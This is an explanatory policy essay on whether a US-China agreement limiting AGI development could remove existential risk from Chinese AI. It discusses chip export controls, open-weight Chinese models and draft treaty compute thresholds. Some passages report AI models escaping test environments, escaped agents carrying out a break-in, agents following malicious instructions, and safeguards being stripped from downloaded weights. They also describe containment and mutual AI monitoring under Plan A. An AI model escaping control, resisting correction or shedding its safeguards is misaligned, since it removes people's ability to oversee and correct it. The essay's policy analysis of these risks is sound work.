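# Could negotiated limits on AGI stop China from becoming a source of existential risk?

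## The question and the argument behind it

A negotiated limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a restriction on its development that two or more states agree to follow as long as the others do. The most debated version would bind the United States and China, which have a "duopoly on advanced AI", according to the historian Niall Ferguson in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). Its supporters fear that one of the two countries, hurrying to beat the other, will build a system that destroys humanity or takes control of its future. In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, called for the two countries to slow down together. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leadership both rejected the idea, as Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

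The question is whether an agreement to limit AGI could remove the danger that might come from China. This is narrower than whether the agreement would be good overall, but stating it still requires a fair number of terms.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The gap between the two may be small. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei worries about what he calls "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies and the speed matter as much as the intelligence, because ten million programs, each as good as a human engineer and working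 through the night, would change what a country can do.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. One route to it is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The fear is of losing control of systems so capable that people would get no second chance, though a smaller loss of control need not be a catastrophe. Another route is that a government or company could use perfectly obedient AI to take power over everyone else and keep it. Amodei lists this as a separate danger, and it may well call for a separate remedy.

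A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. Developers train a model by running a long computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. They then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, the computing power supplied mostly by specialised chips. Compute is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP consists of ten million billion billion operations. Slower chips take longer to complete a run but don't change its total FLOP, so the total is a convenient measure to write into an agreement.

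"Super intelligence" has recently become easy to misread in official documents. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the new term covers exactly what US law already called AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The order left existing legal definitions alone, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, and California's governor instructed state agencies to keep the old term. So when American officials announce talks with Beijing on "super intelligence", the subject could be almost any software with some machine learning in it, even a spam filter. In the technology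 industry, "superintelligence" as one word usually keeps its older and much narrower meaning.

### The objection that China will not stop

People who propose slowing down AI in the West soon hear a standard reply. Effective Altruism Forum user DMMF recorded it as the claim that "If we don't build AGI, then China will", and that this would be the worse world to live in. The reply combines a prediction about what China would do with a judgement about whose AGI people should fear more, and someone could accept either without the other.

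DMMF doubted the prediction because Chinese firms had trouble getting advanced chips and powerful AI might threaten the Communist Party's hold on the country. Others on the thread were unconvinced. One pointed out that AI already helps the party stay in power, that risk has never deterred everyone who wants power, and that states which see a narrow window of opportunity tend to be the dangerous ones. Another thought Chinese talk of safety meant little, since a country that is behind gives up nothing by showing restraint. Several of them claimed that China was far behind, which has become harder to defend. In 2025, after the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post described Chinese firms as close behind the American leaders and in some respects ahead.

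Amodei's January essay states the objection more carefully. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, its rivals will do the work almost as quickly. If every company in the democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the money and military power at stake and the lack of any means of enforcement.

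This is a serious argument against a unilateral pause, which one country adopts whatever the others do. But the best-known advocates of a pause do not ask for that. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing talks with China and an opponent keeps denouncing unilateral surrender, and it includes the actual positions of some prominent campaigners. The activist group PauseAI wants a treaty that China signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most famous proponent of a pause, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to show they are willing to stop, so that no country falls behind by doing so. David Krueger, a speaker at protests for a pause, wants the heads of AI companies to agree to a conditional pause first, then the US and China, then everyone else.

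The supporter in the dialogue names some worthwhile objections, each to a different step in the case for an agreement. China might refuse to sign, or it might sign and cheat. A pause might also deprive people of AI's benefits, though the supporter would pause only the training of new models and let existing ones keep running.

### Six premises

The claim that a negotiated limit could stop China from becoming a source of existential risk rests on six premises:

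1. Chinese developers or the Chinese state could create AI that endangers humanity.
2. Measures that the United States and its allies take on their own cannot rule this out.
3. Some limit on AI development, if both countries kept it, would prevent it.
4. Both countries gain more from keeping the limit than from racing.
5. Each country could detect a breach by the other and answer it in time.
6. Both governments could come to agree.

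The implications depend on which premise is false. If the first is false, Chinese AI poses no danger to negotiate about. If the second is false, Washington can handle the problem alone and a treaty is at most a convenience. It is worse if any of the remaining four is false, because the danger remains and this kind of diplomacy cannot remove it.

The second premise gets some support from Amodei, who has pressed for years to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. This is the best-known one-sided measure, and he thinks it works. But even he expects it to delay powerful AI in China by a few years at most, because over a longer period the country will make its own chips.

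The third premise is open to doubt because a limit might only delay the danger. Amodei thinks a worldwide pause could give researchers at least one or two more years to work on safety and alignment (the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend), according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). That time would be very valuable if the researchers succeeded, but if the pause ended first, the danger would remain. The South China Morning Post article proposes a treaty without a fixed term. It would restrict development only if and when models came too close to being able to cause a global threat, and a network of AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge which models were safe. More detailed proposals include a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one called Plan A.

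The fourth and fifth premises depend on each other. The same article treats the race as a coordination problem in which each government might regulate AI if it could be sure the other would too, but holds off for fear of giving the other an advantage. A treaty is the classic answer to that fear, but it works only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing, and early enough. Discovering a secret training project doesn't help a government if the project has already given its rival a decisive advantage.

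The sixth needs its own argument, since governments turn down beneficial bargains often enough to put it in doubt. Leaders may not believe in the danger, or may believe in it but distrust the other side more.

### What "could" commits anyone to

The claim that an agreement could remove the danger is weaker than a forecast that Washington and Beijing will sign one. Evidence that they won't sign does not automatically count against the weaker claim.

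There is plenty of evidence against the forecast. Ten days before a planned meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". Paul Triolo, who follows technology policy at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that any agreement was "a long way" off. The two countries had not even agreed on which models to test or how to test them.

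Someone can accept all of this and still think the attempt worthwhile, as Amodei seems to. On 6 December 2026 he wrote that American companies should not pause unless China did too. He called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try". He considers a looser outcome more realistic, in which democracies constrain China with export and security controls while China slows its own AI for fear of what it might do to the Communist Party. Even if that worked, it would not show that the six premises were right, because the slowdown would not come from a bargain.

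Political conditions also change. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue wants a preliminary framework ready in case a "warning shot", an alarming event short of catastrophe, makes both governments more willing to agree to limits.

The useful reading of "could" is that governments recognisably like the present ones could reach the agreement, and that the means of checking it either exist or could be built before they are needed. This excludes an agreement that would work only if China acquired a free press and American companies stopped seeking profit.

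### Why the question cannot be about China alone

Beijing would accept a limit on AGI only if it also bound the United States, whose companies are ahead. China would see a treaty that restrained only China as a way to keep it in second place.

Many in China already read the American proposals this way. Forlini found that calls for a slowdown were seen there as an attempt to preserve the American lead, much like the restrictions on chip exports. Amodei's letter of September 2026 is unlikely to have helped, because he asked for a "speed limit" on both countries while repeating that the US should not sell China advanced chips. A professor at the University of Hong Kong called the letter "self-serving editorializing" that arrived as the gap was closing. A negotiator would have to deal with this suspicion whether or not the professor is right about Amodei's motives.

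Ferguson favours arms control for AI and draws on the Cold War to argue for it. Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up with the United States. He thinks China, by contrast, needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American first move. He adds that the United States, whose declared strategy is "global AI dominance", must restrain itself too. His claim about China is open to doubt, since a government that is behind may decide to catch up first, as the Soviets did, but the need for American restraint is harder to dispute.

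An American system that escaped human control would endanger people in China as much as people in California. A limit that applied only to Chinese laboratories could therefore succeed completely and still leave humanity facing the same risk from elsewhere.

### The main camps

Advocates of a halt, such as PauseAI and Yudkowsky, want to stop the development of more advanced AI. US Senator Bernie Sanders has called for legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Advocates of a managed slowdown, who have included Amodei and Altman since September, want development to continue at a pace that the US and China set together. Advocates of keeping a US lead see Chinese leadership in AI as the outcome to prevent, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence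 Innovation and Security* (2026) gives continued American leadership as an official aim. People who doubt that AI poses an existential risk see nothing for a treaty limiting AGI to prevent. According to Amodei, the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that machines have no source for an impulse to turn on people.

The second and third camps overlap, and Amodei has argued for both positions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he urged democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Three months later he called for a speed limit agreed with China. He had already connected the two ideas in January, when he described a lead over autocracies as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Chinese officials have no obvious reason to find this plan reassuring, since the slower pace depends on China staying behind.

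## How Chinese AI could endanger humanity, and what one-sided measures can prevent

The danger from China depends partly on how capable its AI is. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones, and the gap changes with nearly every release.

### How far China trails

The strongest open-weight model in the world is Chinese. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download, run and modify. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the company's earlier Kimi K3 with a good deal more training. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that when K3 came out in July, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the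 United States within "weeks".

Test scores do not translate directly into time, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model (one that its developer keeps on its own servers) first matched an open-weight model's score. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek's R1. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's figure had risen to 93 days because 29 days had passed since its release.

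Other measures put China further back. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, though it counts open models from every country. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

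The gap also changes quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 at launch on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the leader. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points below the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). These comparisons use only public models, and Raschka points out that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real gap could be larger.

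Still, a gap of this size is little reassurance in the long run. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) all aim to build AGI. If American companies can build it, Chinese companies will probably be able to follow, unless something widens the gap first. AI that speeds up AI research might widen it, because a three-month lead could then matter far more than it does today.

### What CNAS found

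*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), an assessment of Chinese AI published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the models of seven leading developers. It argues that the US government should focus on what Chinese systems can do rather than how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better at it.

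Remler describes two ways the risks reach the United States. The Chinese Communist Party can use AI directly, for weapons, hacking, surveillance, propaganda and industrial power. Chinese models can also spread abroad, where hostile states and criminals adopt them and businesses come to depend on them.

Remler cites US government tests in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions when they ran on DeepSeek's models than when they ran on American ones. DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as two American models. The share of harmful biological questions that Tencent's models refused fell from 98 to 6 per cent when the company moved to models that reason step by step. Refusal rates at Tencent and other developers recovered only after public tests exposed the drop, which suggests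 to Remler that Chinese developers add safety measures to match published scores. He found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing a model for biological risks.

Most of these results come from models that are a year or more old, and Remler had few independent tests to draw on. The results are therefore better evidence about developers' habits than about what Chinese models do today. Those habits still matter, because a company that fixes only what outsiders measure will miss problems they didn't think to test for.

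His subject is American national security, so most of the harms he describes fall well short of existential risk. He mentions uncontrolled AI mainly to say that it may not be unique to Chinese systems, and his framework doesn't cover how fear of China might affect American companies. Adding these two risks gives four ways Chinese AI could contribute to a permanent catastrophe: a Chinese laboratory loses control of its own system, the Chinese state uses AGI to dominate everyone else for good, outsiders misuse a powerful downloaded model, or fear of a Chinese lead makes laboratories elsewhere reckless.

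### A Chinese laboratory loses control

For Chinese AI to endanger humanity through loss of control, a Chinese company would have to train a system that could evade or resist correction. The system would also have to pursue something its developers did not intend, and the developers would have to miss or ignore the warning signs.

The danger doesn't require malice or a particular form of government. The technical problem is the same in Beijing as in San Francisco, and so far the symptoms look similar. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that a Chinese model, like American ones, has got past the limits of a test environment. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a newspaper column by Thorbecke (2026), cites a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that the behaviour of agents can be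 "untrustworthy".

The thin safety testing that Remler describes might make an accident more likely in China, but American companies are ahead and will probably reach dangerous capabilities first. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke thinks acceleration is the wrong answer for both countries, and cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who warns that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

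A limit that both countries kept would remove this danger for as long as it lasted, provided it halted development before anyone could build an uncontrollable system.

### The Chinese state becomes permanently dominant

Unlike an accident, this danger requires Chinese developers to have solved the problem of control, because the AI would have to obey the party. China would also need a capability that nobody else could counter, and rivals would have to be unable to ever reverse the resulting advantage.

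There is good evidence that the state could take charge of a private company's AGI. Remler points to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and argues that no Chinese company is legally or politically able to refuse the party. In one set of records of Chinese military AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, 70 per cent of the winners were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership.

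The evidence that dominance would follow, let alone last, is much weaker. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, imagines that Zhipu builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In one of its three scenarios, the security services keep the full version and the public gets a weakened one. Beijing then uses the model against poorly defended countries and frightens Paraguay into dropping its recognition of Taiwan. Four ChinaTalk writers put the chance of this scenario at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. Even in this scenario, China avoids provoking the United States and nothing irreversible happens. The claim that China could go on to rule humanity permanently needs a further argument about what superintelligence would make possible, and that argument has little to do with China in particular.

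However, the danger is partly specific to China. An American president or company with an obedient superintelligence could attempt something similar, but would have to overcome courts, elections and a free press. The Chinese leadership faces no such obstacles, and Remler stresses that it tolerates no independent centres of power.

If neither country built AGI, neither could use it to dominate the other. The Chinese Communist Party would keep its existing surveillance and censorship, and could improve them with whatever AI the limit allowed. The incentive to cheat would be strongest for a government that wanted dominance, because it would gain most from being the only one to break the agreement.

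### Outsiders misuse a downloaded model

Here the model would have to give real help to people planning enormous harm, its safeguards would have to fail, and defenders would have to fall behind. The second condition is already easy to meet. Remler notes that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model at little cost, and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

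Moonshot tried a different precaution with K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that the company removed this material from both the training data and the simulated environments where the model practised, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

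The company then measured the effect on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 per cent, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent. So the precaution lowered the score, but the model's general improvement raised it by much more. Someone who understands software well enough to build it can often work out how to break it, and the same seems to be true of AI. Leaving material out of training is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse, since an attacker has less to uncover. But one company's restraint has limited effect when others also publish their models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

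Remler expected Chinese models to become seriously useful to attackers during 2026, and they appear to have. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that a Chinese model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Defenders benefit from open models too. The Straits Times describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Z.AI model to investigate a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents after more restricted American models proved less useful.

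Hacking alone is unlikely to destroy humanity. Biological weapons are the greater worry, though the evidence on them is unsettled. On a test of practical virology, R1 scored 38.6 per cent on the text-only questions, against a human average of 22.6 per cent, but Remler says it is still unclear how such abilities affect the risk of misuse.

American open-weight models pose this danger too. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure, so losing every Chinese model would set attackers back roughly three months.

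A limit on development is also poorly suited to this problem. It would do nothing about models already in circulation, and a ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would deal with the problem without restricting research. Beijing may have its own reasons to move in this direction. In October it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and Reuters had reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, as ChinaTalk notes. China's security services would like to use such a model abroad, but they don't want the party's enemies to have its capabilities.

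### Fear of China makes others reckless

In this case the catastrophe happens in an American laboratory, or perhaps a British or French one, and China contributes only by seeming to be close behind. This requires that companies cut corners on safety because they believe a Chinese rival is about to overtake them, and that they would be willing to take more care if they didn't believe it.

The belief features in the American debate, where it underlies the standard reply to calls for a slowdown. Thorbecke rejects this "inevitability rhetoric" partly because China regulates AI heavily. It is harder to tell how much the belief changes what companies do, since American firms have plenty of reason to race each other. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), observed that OpenAI, Anthropic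 and Google released one flagship after another in September and October 2026 while posturing about the need to slow down. Chinese developers released no flagship in the two months before K3.1 Pro. If fear of China were the American companies' main motive, this would have been a natural time to ease off.

An American company that wrongly thinks China is two weeks behind will rush as much as one that is right. An agreement could therefore help even if China had never been close to AGI, as long as American companies believed China was complying. If they didn't believe this, the agreement could make things worse, because they would imagine a secret Chinese project and race against it.

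An American lead can also push Chinese developers to go faster. Xu suggested that China should speed up, and 佘 was relieved that K3.1 Pro had ended a humiliating lull.

### How the chip controls work

Washington can do more on its own about permanent dominance by China than about the other three dangers, mainly by denying China computing power.

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions have grown unevenly but steadily, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The reasoning is that a developer with fewer or slower chips spends longer on each training run and has less computing power for experiments and for serving customers.

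Chinese companies have found that when they cannot import a chip, they can rent one in Malaysia or Singapore and use it over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access the "path of least resistance".

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second by the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, rates just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need about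 a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which is far too slow to compete at the frontier.

Several details make the rule harder to evade. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips built into larger foreign products. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need one too. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

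### The case that denial buys time

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that chip shortages hurt them. Remler quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Zhipu said it was "pushing every chip to its limit" just to run its models for users. Remler also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exported no advanced chips there.

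The new rule could hurt more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI has already missed its planned November release date for its next flagship model, and the rule could push the launch into 2027.

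Part of Z.AI's delay also comes from American companies getting better at preventing distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one, gaining some of the benefit of a rival's expensive training run at a much lower price. Chinese companies have faced both pressures at once this autumn, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes their prospects as bleak.

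These reports deserve some caution because the figures for Moonshot and Z.AI come from unnamed sources and are expectations about a rule that was a week old. How far a longer interval between releases would set a company back also depends on how fast its models keep improving. If Moonshot improves its models as fast as before but releases them half as often, its newest model will on average be only three months older than it would have been. If each release brings the same improvement as before but takes twice as long, Moonshot will fall another six months behind for every year that American companies keep up their pace. The second case fits a shortage of computing power better.

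Even the second reading describes only a delay. A delay could help if researchers used the time to learn how to control AI, or if governments used it to agree on limits.

### The case that denial only delays

Three years ago Rhodium Group, a research firm, described the controls as a "big bet" that time was on America's side while China tried to replace American technology. The results since then are mixed. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the early rules repeatedly failed to account for Chinese ingenuity. Developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, although this was wasteful. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor much more advanced than the controls were supposed to let China make.

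The scarcity of chips also gives Chinese developers a reason to make their models more efficient. Z.AI's latest model, GLM-5.4, builds on one with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Distillation is another substitute for chips, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that its growing use could undercut the controls.

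Chinese observers dispute how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to original changes in its design. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro is a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on copying, because Moonshot improved it after the American companies had strengthened their defences. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training and retains whatever K3 learned before the defences improved. The next model that Moonshot trains from scratch will be a better test.

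The United States has also weakened its own restrictions by allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that these sales give Chinese developers high-end computing power they would otherwise lack. A stricter government could end the sales, but even Amodei accepts that it could not keep China from eventually making good chips of its own. Denying China foreign chips also gives it a strong reason to develop its own sooner.

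### Whether a lead can be spent

Supporters of the controls can reply that the United States doesn't need to hold China back forever if it uses its lead to get through the dangerous period carefully. This is Amodei's idea of a buffer that democracies "spend" on safety. They would build a lead, slow down while researchers make the next generation of systems safe, and finish before China catches up.

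The present American lead is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes a worldwide pause would give researchers. If American companies stopped today and Chinese ones did not, an open-weight Chinese model could match the best public American one in about three months, judging by Raschka's figures. Stronger private models might extend the lead to about six months, but probably not to two years.

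American companies would need time to build a longer lead. Suppose the new rule halves the speed of every Chinese developer, which is the worst case implied by Moonshot's expectation. Extending the lead from three months to twelve would then take a year and a half, and only if American companies kept going at full speed. By the time the lead was long enough to allow a pause, they might already have built the systems they had wanted to pause before building.

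No single American company can use the country's lead over China to slow down, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have little or no lead over one another, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind an American rival long before a Chinese one. The US government could order all of them to slow down, but that would be the unilateral pause that opponents of a slowdown have always objected to.

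The United States can also take other measures by itself. Most of Remler's recommendations concern finding out what Chinese models can do, for example by publishing a security assessment within 72 hours of each release. The Commerce Department had completed only three assessments by June, all weeks or months late. Prompt assessments would help defenders, but they would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Sabotaging Chinese data centres might stop that, but it would risk a war.

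So the second premise looks sound. One-sided measures can delay Chinese AGI, perhaps by years, and make China less likely to reach it first. They cannot prevent it permanently, and they do nothing about an American system that escapes control. They are compatible in principle with a negotiated limit, since Washington could offer to relax the controls as part of a bargain. It is less clear whether they make Beijing more willing to bargain, because they arouse suspicion there.

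## What a limit would forbid

One-sided measures can delay Chinese AGI but cannot rule it out. According to the third premise, a limit on AI development could rule it out if the United States and China both complied. Whether that is true depends on what the limit forbids, and the main proposals differ widely. One would ban even some training runs smaller than those that produced models anyone can already download. Another would let American and Chinese companies build AGI and stop them only later, on the way to superintelligence.

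### A halt below today's frontier

The strictest detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. The treaty is aimed at superintelligence, but it would stop development earlier, before anyone has an AGI that could take over AI research and reach superintelligence by itself.

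Developers could train models freely up to 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit their code, their data and an estimate of the run's size, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and monitors could halt them if the model began to show worrying abilities. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

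Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while the size of a training run is easy to define and measure.

A ceiling on FLOP would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were, so each country would have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared facilities. Inspectors could then check that nobody was using them for banned training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models for customers.

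The draft would also ban research on substantially better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread a training run over many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing such work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would maintain the definitions and thresholds. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This makes the limits hard to relax, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength, but also hard to tighten. If the United States supported an emergency reduction in a threshold and China did not, the old threshold would return after thirty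 days.

The agreement has no end date. The halt could last for decades, until alignment researchers have had years of success and governments have dealt with problems such as misuse and the concentration of power.

### The thresholds in chips and days

An H100 can perform just under 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is realistic. A thousand chips together manage 4 × 10^17. Dividing 10^24 by that number gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same sum for other clusters gives:

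| H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 750 | 9 hours | 39 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

No one could run more than sixteen chips without monitoring. A cluster of that size could pass the reporting threshold in under three weeks but would need five years to reach the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days and two years because they assume higher efficiency and lower-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast.

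The new American export rule requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies once they have roughly 750 chips. A cluster of that size is much too small to compete at the frontier, but it could exceed MIRI's ceiling in less than six weeks.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that much, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their current training runs. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10^26 useful operations in three months, which is 300 times the limit, and the largest runs of late 2026 are probably at least that big.

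Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since it required the great powers to scrap dozens of warships.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found other proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to PauseAI's 10^25. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Some of the proposals would only regulate training runs above the threshold, while others would ban them or reserve them for an international laboratory.

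### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, would let AI advance much further. Its first scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published a second, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In this scenario, the US government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave as they plausibly would, including by cheating when that benefits them. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

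Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, describe a scenario in which the two countries reach a deal in 2029. They declare their chips and stop training new models while they negotiate the details, though existing models keep running. Training then resumes in monitored data centres under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035, when models have reached the level of top human experts, the ceiling stops rising. Development resumes in 2040 if researchers have solved alignment by then. If they haven't, the pause can go on indefinitely.

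Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the plan rests on four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread the technology widely, and keep progress reversible. Transparency means that companies publish how they train their models and let outsiders use them, but it doesn't include publishing the weights of frontier models. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes two reasons: a secret project could start from downloaded weights, and anyone can strip out their safeguards. Moonshot probably could not have published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro under this rule.

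Reversibility is a problem because the world would keep making chips during the slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal then collapsed, the two countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. The scenario's solution is to build China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each country would expect its rival to seize these data centres if the deal broke down, so it would destroy its own chips first. This would be hard for both governments to accept, because each would have to put some of its most valuable infrastructure within easy reach of the other's army.

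Plan A allows AGI. Both countries would have models that match top human experts by the mid-2030s, and such models meet any ordinary definition of AGI. The plan relies on containing these models while they do useful work, especially alignment research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes data centres with network connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries monitoring one another. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan sets its ceiling below that level. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments carried out the plan.

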